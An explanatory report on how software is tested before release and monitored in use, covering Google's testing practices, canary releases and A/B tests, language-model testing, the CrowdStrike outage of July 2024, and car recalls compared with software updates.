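# How software and AI systems are tested before release and monitored in use

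## How software is tested before release and watched afterwards

Software testing checks whether a program does what its makers intend. Some of it happens before release, away from real users, and is called lab evaluation (AI developers also call it offline evaluation). The rest is field monitoring, in which the maker watches how the product behaves after release through automatic measurements, user reports and incident records. Companies that run large web services do both all the time, because they change their programs constantly and can repair a fault for far less than it costs a carmaker to recall a car. The economist Robin Hanson, among others, expects this ordinary kind of testing to work for AI too. Other writers think AI violates the conditions this testing depends on. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing the ordinary methods and which faults each one misses.

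Suppose a programmer at a large online shop rewrites the code that calculates delivery charges. The shop's servers answer 10 million requests an hour, so a mistake could reach every customer by evening.

### From the programmer's desk to the shared code

The first tests are unit tests, each of which runs one small piece of the program by itself with a known input and compares the output with the right answer. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in a Google book on software engineering, gives a very small example in which a calculator subtracts 5 from 2 and the test fails unless the result is −3. The shop's programmer would write a few dozen tests like this, including one for a parcel exactly on the weight limit. Unit tests catch mistakes within a single piece of logic, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten case.

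Pieces of software that work separately can fail when combined. If the new code uses kilograms and the warehouse database uses grams, both can pass their unit tests but together treat a 2-kilogram parcel as a 2-tonne one. Integration tests, which run several pieces together, catch such mismatches. End-to-end tests drive the whole service as a customer would, from the search box to payment. Google's *Larger Testing* describes them as using several of the real components a program depends on, and fewer stand-ins. That makes them good at finding wrong settings, which unit tests don't check. They are also slow, and Google (2021) advises teams to focus them on the paths through a product that matter most to users.

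Terms such as "unit test" and "integration test" are less precise than textbooks suggest. For *What Types of Automated Tests do Developers Write?*, Ivanković, Rimanić and colleagues (2025) asked three developers, each with more than ten years' experience, to sort a sample of Google's tests into types such as these. The developers hardly agreed, and the researchers stopped the exercise before discussing a quarter of the sample. Google itself sorts tests by size. A small test must run within a single process, a medium test must run on a single machine, and a large test may use as many machines as it needs.

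Programmers write tests for the inputs they think of, and fuzzing covers some of the others. A fuzzing program generates many random inputs, or corrupts ordinary ones, and feeds them to the code. These inputs might include a postcode of ten thousand characters or a parcel with a negative weight. Fuzzing finds crashes, endless loops and memory-handling errors, which attackers also look for.

Every test needs a way to decide whether the output is correct, which engineers call the test oracle. It can be a known answer, a rule, a person or another program. The oracle for the subtraction is a known answer. Nobody has worked out the proper charge for a random postcode in advance, so the fuzzer can only check that the program doesn't crash and that the charge isn't negative, which is a much weaker oracle. A program can pass thousands of tests with weak oracles and still charge the wrong price on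 every order. Ivanković and colleagues distinguish similar grades among ordinary tests, some of which check for an exact value while others check only that a number is positive, or that there is any output at all.

Even with a perfect oracle, most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. For example, a calculator that always returned −3 would pass the test above. To rule out every error without a mathematical proof, a tester would have to try every pair of numbers. With 32-bit whole numbers, a common size, there are 2<sup>64</sup> pairs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. A web shop has far more possible inputs than a calculator. Programmers therefore test a tiny sample of inputs,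 and much depends on how well they choose it.

Next a colleague reads the change. Google requires at least one other engineer to review all code before it enters the shared code base, and Bender notes that good tests reduce the reviewer's work. Review catches mistakes in what the programmer meant the code to do. If the programmer misunderstood the delivery rules, the tests will repeat the misunderstanding, and only a second person is likely to notice.

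### Running the old tests again

A change to the code that calculates delivery charges can break an unrelated feature, such as the page that prints invoices. Engineers call it a regression when something that worked before a change works worse after it. To catch regressions, they keep their old tests and run the whole collection, called the regression suite, as the code changes.

Google adopted automated testing after trouble with its own search engine. In 2005, Bender writes, the team behind the server that answers search queries had little confidence in its own changes, and at one point it had to undo more than 80% of its releases because of faults that affected users. The lead engineer then required tests with every change and had them run continuously. Within a year the number of emergency releases fell by half, although the team was making more changes than ever. This evidence comes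 from one team, and other changes that year may have contributed. Bender's argument for automated tests does not depend on this case. A hundred excellent engineers who each make one mistake a month still produce about five new bugs every working day, and a test, once written, can check the changes that all of them make.

The volume of testing has grown greatly. An undated set of slides by Micco, *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google*, gives 4.2 million tests and 150 million test runs a day, while Ivanković and colleagues count billions of runs a day. Google does not run every test on each change, and Memon, Nickell and colleagues (2017) reported in *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* that it could not. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google runs a limited set of tests before a change enters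 the shared code, then a fuller round on many changes at once. In three months, the fuller rounds found about 20,000 separate breakages that the first set had missed, each after a delay of an hour or two. The researchers then trained a model to predict which tests were likely to fail and ran those tests more often, which cut the median delay from 107 minutes to 37.

Regression testing assumes that a test run twice on the same code gives the same result, as Ziftci and Cavalcanti, two Google engineers, point out. This assumption often fails because of "flaky" tests, which pass and fail on identical code due to, for instance, timing or a fault in the machinery around them. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests were flaky at least occasionally. At a rate of 1.5%, if a project has 1,000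 tests that must all pass before release, about 15 will fail for no good reason. About 84% of the cases in which a passing test began to fail involved a flaky one. Engineers responded by rerunning tests or ignoring them, and Micco concedes that they sometimes ignored a real fault. The figures are ten years old, but the pattern is still a problem because Google has found that flakiness rises steeply with test size, so the tests closest to real use tend to be the least dependable.

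Before any customer sees the new charges, the shop's own staff can use them for a while. Software developers call this dogfooding, from "eating your own dog food". Staff notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as confusing wording or a charge that looks odd. Google's engineers did the same with a new version of the system that automatically undoes bad changes. They first offered it to volunteers within the company and checked by hand more than 250 of the changes it had undone. It had picked the wrong change in 5 of them, according to Kondareddy and colleagues. But staff are a poor sample of customers, because they know the product and there are few of them.

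### Release in stages

The change has now passed every test in the lab. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, explains that Google's reliability engineers still assume any new release may contain a bug, since some bugs appear only in real use. The test environment is never quite the same as the live service, and real customers do things that no test covers. So the shop uses a staged rollout, giving the new version to a small share of its traffic and widening that share only if the measurements stay normal. The first stage is called the canary, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, calls the rest of the service the control, because it keeps running the old version and engineers can compare the canary with it.

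The number of failed requests is proportional to the share of traffic a faulty version receives. In that chapter's example, the faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it handles. Releasing it to 5% of traffic instead of all of it cuts failures from 20% of all requests to 1% while engineers discover the fault.

The more requests a canary handles, the smaller the rise in errors it can detect. Suppose the shop sends 1% of its 10 million hourly requests to the new version, which makes 100,000. Even on a good day 0.1% of requests fail, because connections drop and machines restart, so the engineers expect about 100 errors in the hour. If errors occur independently of one another, the count usually varies by about its square root, which is 10. A fault that doubles the error rate brings the count to about 200, ten times the usual variation above normal, so the engineers can detect it within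 the hour. A fault that raises the error rate by a tenth brings the count to only about 110, which could easily be chance. The canary would have to run for about nine hours before that rise reached three times the usual variation.

A fault that occurs once in 10 million requests, perhaps for one rare combination of parcel and address, will almost surely pass the canary test. The canary has about a 1% chance of encountering it in an hour and about a 20% chance in a full day, when the single failure would be among some 2,400 ordinary errors. After full release, the fault occurs about once an hour. The shop can tolerate a wrong delivery charge that often, and the method suits services like this, in which a single failure does little harm.

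The calculation also holds only if an hour of traffic resembles all other traffic and the engineers are measuring the right thing. Google warns that speed problems tend to appear only under heavy load, so a canary run in quiet hours may miss them. It also warns that limits that are too loose let bad versions through, while overly strict ones raise false alarms, after which people switch the canary off or stop looking at it. The chapter recommends perhaps a dozen measurements at most, beginning with those that reflect what users notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. It is hard to say how much canary releases prevent in practice, but *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, cites an estimate from the navigation app Waze that they can prevent a quarter of all its incidents and most of those that users notice.

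### A/B tests

A canary release shows whether the new version breaks anything. To find out whether the change is an improvement, companies run an A/B test, in which they randomly give some users the new version and others the old. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change.

Comparing this week with last week, instead of randomising, can misstate the effect of a change. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from a property website. In a randomised comparison over the same two weeks, a new design raised the rate at which visitors clicked by 2.06%. Comparing the new design in the second week with the old design in the first gave an increase of 11.38%, most of which came from differences between the two weeks.

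Such tests are best known for showing how often designers are wrong. Kohavi and colleagues found that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measurement they were meant to improve, a third made no clear difference and a third did harm. They also offered a shirt to any colleague who could guess at least six of eight past results. More than 200 people tried and nobody won. The average was 2.3 correct, slightly worse than blind guessing among three options. Microsoft's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports an even lower success rate for the company's search engine, which its engineers had already tuned heavily. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) list success rates of 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. They caution that the companies may count successes differently.

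When few ideas succeed, more of the apparent winners in A/B tests are false positives. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really help. With the usual settings, the tests will detect 80 of those 100. About 2.5% of the other 900, or 22 to 23 ideas, will also look like winners by luck. So roughly 22% of the apparent winners don't really help.

Detecting a small effect also requires many users. The usual rule is *n* = 16σ²/δ², where *n* is the number of users in each group, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ² is the variance of the measurement, or how much it differs between users. If 3.7% of visitors buy something and the shop wants to detect a 10% relative increase in that share, it needs 41,642 visitors per group. Kohavi and colleagues compare this with a published test that was reported to have raised sales by 337%. They advise readers not to believe that result,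 because the test had only about 80 visitors per group, with 3 buyers in one and 12 in the other.

An A/B test catches changes that work as designed but make the product worse, as judged by the chosen measurement. Kohavi and colleagues describe a plan to add three more offers to the home page of MSN, Microsoft's news portal. The advertising team expected the offers to bring in tens of thousands of dollars a day. In a test on 5% of American visitors, clicks on the rest of the page fell by 0.35%, and once the team had put a price on a click, the loss was larger than the gain. If the team had counted only advertising revenue, the offers would have been added. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, call the choice of measurements a key challenge for anyone who runs such tests, and add that good measurements are still not enough, because people misread them.

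### Telemetry, rollback and post-mortems

After all customers have the new delivery charges, the shop keeps monitoring the software through telemetry, the measurements a product sends back to its maker while in use, such as errors, response times, crashes and completed orders. Telemetry catches faults that appear only after long use or many requests. A program that fails to free a little memory with each order may run well for a week and then crash its server. A fault that occurs once in 10 million requests eventually produces enough cases for an engineer to see what they have in common.

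Monitoring data is useful only if someone looks at it. When Microsoft's Office Online site replaced a yes-or-no rating of its pages with five stars, the number of ratings fell by more than 80%. Kohavi and colleagues report that the company took eight months to detect the fall, analyse it and replace the new version. They add that a 3% drop would probably have gone unnoticed. User reports fill some of the gap, but they often miss small declines in quality because they mainly catch obvious failures.

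Once engineers know that a change does harm, the quickest remedy is usually a rollback, which means returning users to the previous version and looking for the cause afterwards. According to Kondareddy and colleagues, Google's guidelines for its developers recommend this over a hurried repair, and the company has automated rollbacks for changes that break many tests at once. The system acts only when a change has broken at least ten groups of tests, because a wrong diagnosis would undo good work. Rollback works best when each release contains few changes, so that little else is removed with the faulty one. It doesn't reverse what the faulty version has already done outside the program. Customers whom the shop overcharged still need refunds, and emails already sent can't be recalled.

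The last step is the post-mortem, a written account of a failure, its causes and the changes made afterwards. Its purpose is to find the faults in the process that let a bug get as far as it did. In the shop's case, it might lead to a new regression test with parcels in grams, or to a longer canary. Google found from a collection of its own post-mortems that new versions of programs or their settings had triggered most of its incidents, which is a strong reason to take more care at release than at any other time.

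### How a language model is made

A language model reaches its users through many of the same stages as other software, but it is built differently. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the parameters) that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pre-training, the developer's computers process an enormous body of text and repeatedly make small changes to the parameters to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant. Post-training makes it a better one. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. To use the model in a product, the developer adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and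 builds a surrounding program that passes messages between the user and the model, filters some of them, and may connect the model to a search engine or other software.

Engineers write the training program, choose the texts and decide how to score the answers, but they don't write the model's behaviour line by line. That behaviour is spread across the model's parameters, where reviewers can't read it as they would ordinary code. A round of post-training that corrects one fault can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The model can answer the same question differently each time, which undermines the assumption in regression tests that the same input gives the same output. It can also be hard to find an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. Google's *Your mental model for AI testing* describes an app in which a language model invents a motto and a colour scheme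 for a company. Ordinary code can check that the motto is short and the colours are easy to tell apart. The guide uses a second language model with written criteria to judge whether the motto suits the company, and has people check the results before release.

How closely do developers' tests of AI resemble the shop's tests of its delivery charges, and does the resemblance lower or raise the risk?

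## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024: a fault that testing missed

A fault can get past mature testing even in ordinary software, whose engineers wrote every line. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company in Austin, Texas, released a small update that crashed millions of Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch in which the update called for 21 input values but the software supplied only 20.

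CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can detect when a program starts and can block harmful programs from writing files. An error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike releases new versions of the Falcon program and, between them, sends out content files that specify what the program should look for. The program contains templates with blank fields, and the content files fill in those fields with patterns. When something happens on the computer that a template covers, the program compares the details with the patterns, field by field. A pattern can be specific, such as a particular name, or it can match anything.

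### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which programs on a Windows computer use to exchange data. The file that defined the template listed 21 fields, but the program's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the program never had to read the 21st value.

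CrowdStrike tested the template by hand and with 12 automated test cases, which its engineers chose to represent normal use. They selected the patterns for these cases by hand and always put a match-anything pattern in the 21st field. The program doesn't need a value to compare with such a pattern, so it never tried to read the missing 21st value. On 5 March the template also passed a stress test, which checks how a program behaves under heavy load. To create that load, the test sensibly used patterns that matched every possible value, but these could not reveal the fault.

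CrowdStrike released the first content for the template the same day and three more sets between 8 and 24 April. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), all of them worked as expected on customers' computers. None used the 21st field.

On 19 July the company released two more sets, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator compared them with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, so it approved the pattern. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, Falcon tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It read whatever came after the list in memory and treated that as the address of a piece of text. The address didn't exist, so when Falcon tried to read from it, Windows stopped with its blue error screen.

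### Checks that shared an assumption

Several layers of checks usually make a missed fault less likely. If three checks each independently miss a certain fault one time in ten, all three miss it only once in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same mistaken assumption, they miss it together, and the chance of missing it stays at one in ten.

At CrowdStrike, the test cases, the stress test and the earlier releases all accepted anything in the 21st field. The validator did examine that field, but it took the number of values from the same definition that contained the error. It could check the new content against the definition but could not detect that the definition disagreed with the program. CrowdStrike needed a check that didn't rely on the definition, such as counting the values the code actually supplied or loading the new file on a test computer. Its engineers would not have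 needed a sophisticated test oracle, because a crash is about the easiest failure to recognise. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering* similarly criticises CrowdStrike for relying on the validator's approval instead of testing how such updates behaved on real machines.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists three reasons for the company's confidence in the July content: the tests in March, trust in the validator and the success of the earlier releases. Those releases had run successfully for four and a half months, which was good evidence that the template worked with a match-anything pattern in the last field. But neither the releases nor the tests had used a specific pattern there, so CrowdStrike could have run the earlier content for years, on any number of computers, without discovering the fault.

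### Why the update had no staged rollout

New versions of the Falcon program go through unit, integration, performance and stress tests. CrowdStrike's own staff use them first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike skipped most of this process for content files. It stress-tested each new template once, but then relied on the validator to check new content and released it without a staged rollout.

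One reason was speed, since content files exist so that CrowdStrike can respond quickly to new attacks, and a slow release could leave customers exposed to an attack that is already spreading. The company also classed the files as configuration, and stressed in both of its reports that such a file is "not code or a kernel driver". That is correct, but a program's behaviour depends on its settings as well as its code. In July the new settings made existing kernel code do something it had never done.

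The distinction between code and configuration also weakened safeguards outside CrowdStrike. Customers who deliberately stayed a version or two behind still received the July file if they were running version 7.11, which was released in February, or a later one. Each new version of Falcon must pass a long series of Microsoft tests to be certified for Windows. But CrowdStrike ran those tests with the content files available at the time, so certification couldn't cover a file the company wrote months later.

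The need for speed is a weak excuse for the July file, which CrowdStrike released as part of regular operations to gather data on possible new attack techniques. A delay of an hour or two would probably have done customers very little harm.

### Withdrawal and repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was large for such a small share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* cites an estimate that the outage cost affected companies $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights and claims to have lost about $500 million, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike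 Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026).

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had already crashed. Falcon saves content files to the computer's disk, and its kernel driver loads early when Windows starts, to catch malware that also starts early. Affected computers therefore restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again, often before they could download a correction. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* described the remedy as starting the computer in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and deleting the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that someone had to do this on each computer unless the organisation could automate it. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand.

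CrowdStrike couldn't undo its faulty update as quickly as a web shop can roll back a change, because the crashed computers belonged to other organisations and couldn't start. A web shop controls its own servers, and they still work well enough to accept the old version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors (copies of Falcon on Windows computers) online was back to more than 97% of its level before the update by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in use was probably lower.

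### What a first ring of 1% would have changed

If CrowdStrike had used a staged rollout and the first group, or ring, had been a random 1% of the computers that received the July file, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The actual release reached an average of about 109,000 of the affected computers every minute, more than the whole first ring.

Engineers would have noticed the fault quickly, because much of this ring would have gone offline soon after the release, while the number of Falcon computers online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. They would have had to treat missing telemetry as a warning, because a crashed computer can't send any.

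If the update had gone first to a random 1% of computers, all 85,000 of them would still have needed repair. But they would have included only about 400 of Delta's 40,000 servers, and an airline is much more likely to keep flying after a loss of that size. CrowdStrike could have reduced the harm further by starting with its own computers, as it already did for new versions of the program. Delta argues that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, and AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that the judge in its lawsuit repeated this claim. CrowdStrike's description of the fault supports Delta, since the crash came at the next activity on a named pipe.

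### The fixes

The last of the six findings in CrowdStrike's analysis is that content should have a staged rollout. By 6 August 2024, the company had made or scheduled changes at every stage from writing a template to running it on a customer's computer.

| Stage | New layer of protection | Status on 6 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the program | A check that each template's definition and the code agree on the number of values | In use since 27 July |
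| Testing a template | Automated tests with a specific pattern in each field | Complete for existing templates |
| Validating content | A check that content doesn't use more fields than the program supplies | Due by 19 August |
| Testing content | Tests of every new set of patterns, as well as the first | In use |
| Releasing content | A canary, then successively wider rings, with time to collect telemetry between them | In use |
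| Controlling delivery | Customers' choice of when and where to install content | In use, with more options planned |
| Running the program | A check that a value exists before the program reads it | Written on 25 July, due for general release by 9 August |

CrowdStrike also corrected the number of values to 21, expanded its fuzzing and hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code. Either the check during building or the check before reading would have prevented the July crash, but both protect mainly against errors of this kind. A staged rollout limits the damage from any fault that shows up quickly, including one nobody anticipated.

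Most of what outsiders know about CrowdStrike's testing comes from the company itself. In TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competitor, praised the company's response to the crisis but doubted that its analysis was fully transparent. CrowdStrike's technical explanation of the crash is easier to confirm than its account of what it tested before release, because affected customers had their own crash records and Microsoft published a separate analysis. Shareholders who sued the company cited former employees who said it had no test plans and no quality assurance team, which seems inconsistent with the process CrowdStrike describes.

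### Courts, regulators and Windows since 2024

Shareholders sued CrowdStrike, accusing it of misleading them about its testing. Reuters reported that a federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in January 2026 because they had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, though he allowed them to try to amend it. The decision concerned what the company had told investors, so it didn't settle whether the testing was good enough.

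In its lawsuit, the airline Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence for releasing the update without minimal testing or a staged rollout. CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta limits any damages. Both CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of the claims to proceed but dismissed one about misrepresentation before the incident, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit*. The case was still under way in January 2026, and no court appears to have decided since then whether the testing was negligent.

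Airline passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court had dismissed their lawsuit in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act blocks state-law claims related to airline services. In September 2026 a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Curley (2026) in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*. In July 2026 United Airlines and its insurer sued each other over losses from the outage, according to Patti (2026) in *United Airlines, Cyber Insurer Spar Over CrowdStrike Losses*. The US government investigated Delta's prolonged disruption but closed the investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

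In November, Microsoft (2024) announced that security companies in its partner programme would have to release all product updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the effects. CrowdStrike had not released its July update gradually, and the requirement applies to its competitors too. Microsoft also announced Quick Machine Recovery, a way to repair computers remotely when a widespread fault stops them from starting.

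A further change reduces the need for security programs to run in the kernel. Microsoft's Windows endpoint security platform lets them monitor activity and block threats while running outside the kernel, as ordinary applications do. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for July 2025, and Microsoft made the platform generally available on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* lists Falcon support for the first quarter of 2027, but a CrowdStrike executive describes the platform there as a way to "augment" Falcon's kernel protection. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that Microsoft hasn't banned security companies' kernel drivers. A security program outside the kernel can still freeze or apply a wrong rule, but it is less likely to crash the whole computer.

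## Car recalls and software updates: why testing and repair are cheaper for software

Ten days after CrowdStrike's faulty update, about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again. Carmakers in the United States have spent more than a decade replacing one dangerous airbag part, and millions of cars still contain it. Car recalls are useful for comparing physical repairs with software repairs because US law treats both alike. If a fault makes a car unsafe, the maker must recall the car and report the recall's progress to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whether the repair is a new part or new software.

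### The Takata airbags

An airbag inflator is a metal canister of propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. The Japanese supplier Takata used ammonium nitrate as the propellant. After long exposure to heat and humidity, a Takata inflator can rupture and send metal fragments into the car (Carrier Management, 2026). An inflator could therefore pass a crash test when new and become dangerous years later.

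NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reports about 67 million inflators under recall in the United States, in cars from 19 manufacturers. By December 2016 the carmakers had replaced only 12.5 million, or about 18%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016). Parts were scarce, and different cars need different inflators. The Cars.com article *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs* reported that some owners had to come back for a second repair because their first replacement was a similar Takata inflator.

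Two years later, 16.7 million of the 50 million inflators then under recall still needed replacing, according to Insurance Journal's *16.7 Million Recalled Takata Air Bags Still Unrepaired and on U.S. Roads* (2018). In January 2021, about 17 million still needed replacing. Carmakers had made nearly 5 million repairs in 2020 alone, but the recall had meanwhile grown by about 17 million inflators.

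Finding the owners was also hard, since many of the cars were old and had changed hands. Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022) describes a 2002 Honda Accord that Honda recalled in 2011. Honda tried more than 300 times to reach the owner, but the owner never had the car repaired, and the car was later in a fatal crash in Kentucky. Letters from state motor vehicle departments worked better than most methods. NHTSA found that the number of additional repairs rose by 219% on average after the letters went out. Warnings not to drive a car can also help. According to NHTSA, the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under such a warning rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018.

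The vehicle-history company CARFAX estimates that more than 4.8 million vehicles still have the faulty inflators, according to Car Dealership Guy, a trade news site. The inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and injured about 400.

### The Autopilot update

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car within its lane and adjusts its speed to the traffic, but the driver must keep watching the road. In December 2023, after NHTSA had investigated Autopilot crashes for more than two years, Tesla recalled almost every car it had sold in the United States. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla fixed the cars with a wireless software update. Among other changes, the update enlarged the warnings on some models, checked drivers' attention more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended the feature for a week if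 a driver repeatedly ignored warnings.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,031,220 recalled cars. Tesla had repaired 1,821,966 of them, about 90%, by its first report, covering the first three months of 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025. The Takata recalls had reached only about 75% by January 2021, including inflators that carmakers had accounted for in other ways. The comparison slightly favors software because Teslas are newer than most of the Takata cars and have a data connection, though that connection is also why Tesla didn't need to persuade 2 million people to visit a workshop.

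In February 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars whose power steering could fail. The repair was a software update that prevented excess voltage from damaging a circuit board. According to The EV Report, Tesla had begun sending the update to cars in October 2023, 16 months before the recall, and complaints fell afterwards. NHTSA later closed its investigation, according to Reuters' *US safety agency ends power steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs*.

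In 2026 Jeep's parent company recalled 1,076,999 Wranglers and Gladiators because a loose electrical connection in the power steering could start a fire, even in a parked car with the engine off. Dealers must inspect each car and repair or replace the parts if needed. ClubAlfa's *Jeep Wrangler and Gladiator investigation closed following recall* reports that NHTSA knew of 51 fires and advised owners to park outside, away from buildings, until their cars were repaired.

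### Where the savings come from

A carmaker that wants to test an airbag in a real crash has to destroy a car. Computer simulations reduce the number of crashes needed, but the carmaker still needs some real ones to check the simulations. Repeating a software test takes only a little computer time, which is why Google can run billions of tests a day.

Extra copies of a software update also cost almost nothing. Tesla could copy its update as often as it liked. Each replacement airbag inflator needs metal, propellant and factory time, and in 2016 carmakers couldn't get enough of them.

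Software also makes it cheaper to observe a product in use. An airbag inflator sends no measurements to its maker, so engineers have to remove and fire it to learn its condition, or wait for a crash. When NHTSA examined the Autopilot repair, it asked Tesla for the date each car installed the update, the number of warnings drivers received each week, and the miles they drove with Autopilot on and off. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists these and many other measurements.

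The largest saving is usually in delivering the repair. The round figures below are invented. They assume a recall of 2 million cars in which designing and testing the repair costs $20 million, whether the repair is a part or a program.

| Cost per car | New inflator | Wireless update |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and testing the repair | $10 | $10 |
| The part | $60 | $0 |
| An hour of a mechanic's time | $120 | $0 |
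| Letters and reminders | $5 | $1 |
| Sending the data | $0 | $0.50 |
| Total | $195 | $11.50 |

With these figures the inflator costs about 17 times as much as the update, even without counting the owner's lost morning. If the repair is faulty, delivering a replacement costs $185 a car for the inflator and $1.50 for the update.

The update's cost advantage depends on the number of cars. Most of its cost is design and testing, which the company pays for once. If the recall covered only 10,000 cars, design and testing would cost $2,000 a car, and the total per car would be $2,185 for the inflator and $2,001.50 for the update. The update would save only about 8%. Software is much cheaper to repair than hardware when its maker can spread the cost of design and testing over many copies, as Tesla, Google and the developers of popular AI models can.

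### Where software is expensive

An update can't mend broken hardware. Tesla's steering update protected circuit boards that still worked, but once a board had failed, a mechanic had to replace the control unit to restore power steering. An update also can't add equipment that a car lacks. In April 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, acknowledged that millions of cars built between 2019 and 2023 have computers and cameras that aren't good enough for driving without supervision. Many of their owners had paid thousands of dollars for that ability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Hands-on repair can be necessary even when the hardware is sound, as it was when CrowdStrike's update stopped computers from starting.

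Some users never install an update. Two years after the Autopilot recall, 23,728 Teslas still didn't have the repair, even though the cars have a data connection and Tesla wants to update them. Tesla repaired 1,858 cars in the last quarter of 2025, and at that rate the rest would take about three more years. Developers of AI models can't update copies that people have downloaded to their own machines.

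Certification adds a cost largely separate from copying and delivering the software. If a company changes the software in a medical device, it may have to repeat many of its tests and ask a regulator to approve the new version. A change that takes an afternoon to make might need months of work to show that it is safe. This gives companies a reason to save up small corrections for one large release, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a new fault.

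Tests also become expensive when a person has to judge the results. Suppose a company wants to check 1,000 answers from a language model that gives medical information. The computer can produce the answers for a few dollars. If a doctor needs three minutes to judge each one and earns $150 an hour, the judging takes 50 hours and costs $7,500. The company has to pay this again for every new version, because the new model will give different answers. Using a second language model as the judge lowers the cost, but people still have to check its work.

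### Whether late repairs cost more

Programmers have long believed that a fault costs far more to fix the longer it stays in a program. The belief owes much to figures from large projects that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in the 1970s and 1980s. If it is right, companies should spend heavily on finding faults early, even though updates are cheap.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested the belief that faults take more effort to repair in later phases than soon after programmers introduce them. Across 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, the study found no consistent or substantial increase in effort. A 2021 review of the same title on Never Work in Theory, a site about software research, accepts that the older theory rested on careful analysis of the data available then, but argues that better data should change people's minds.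 Engineers can also test and release changes more quickly now than in Boehm's time.

The finding covers only the work of repairing a fault, not the damage the fault does before it is repaired. By this measure, CrowdStrike's correction of its mismatched values took little work, even though the outage was costly for its customers. Menzies and Boehm can therefore both be right about some projects, because a late correction may take an engineer no longer than an early one but come after the fault has done great damage.

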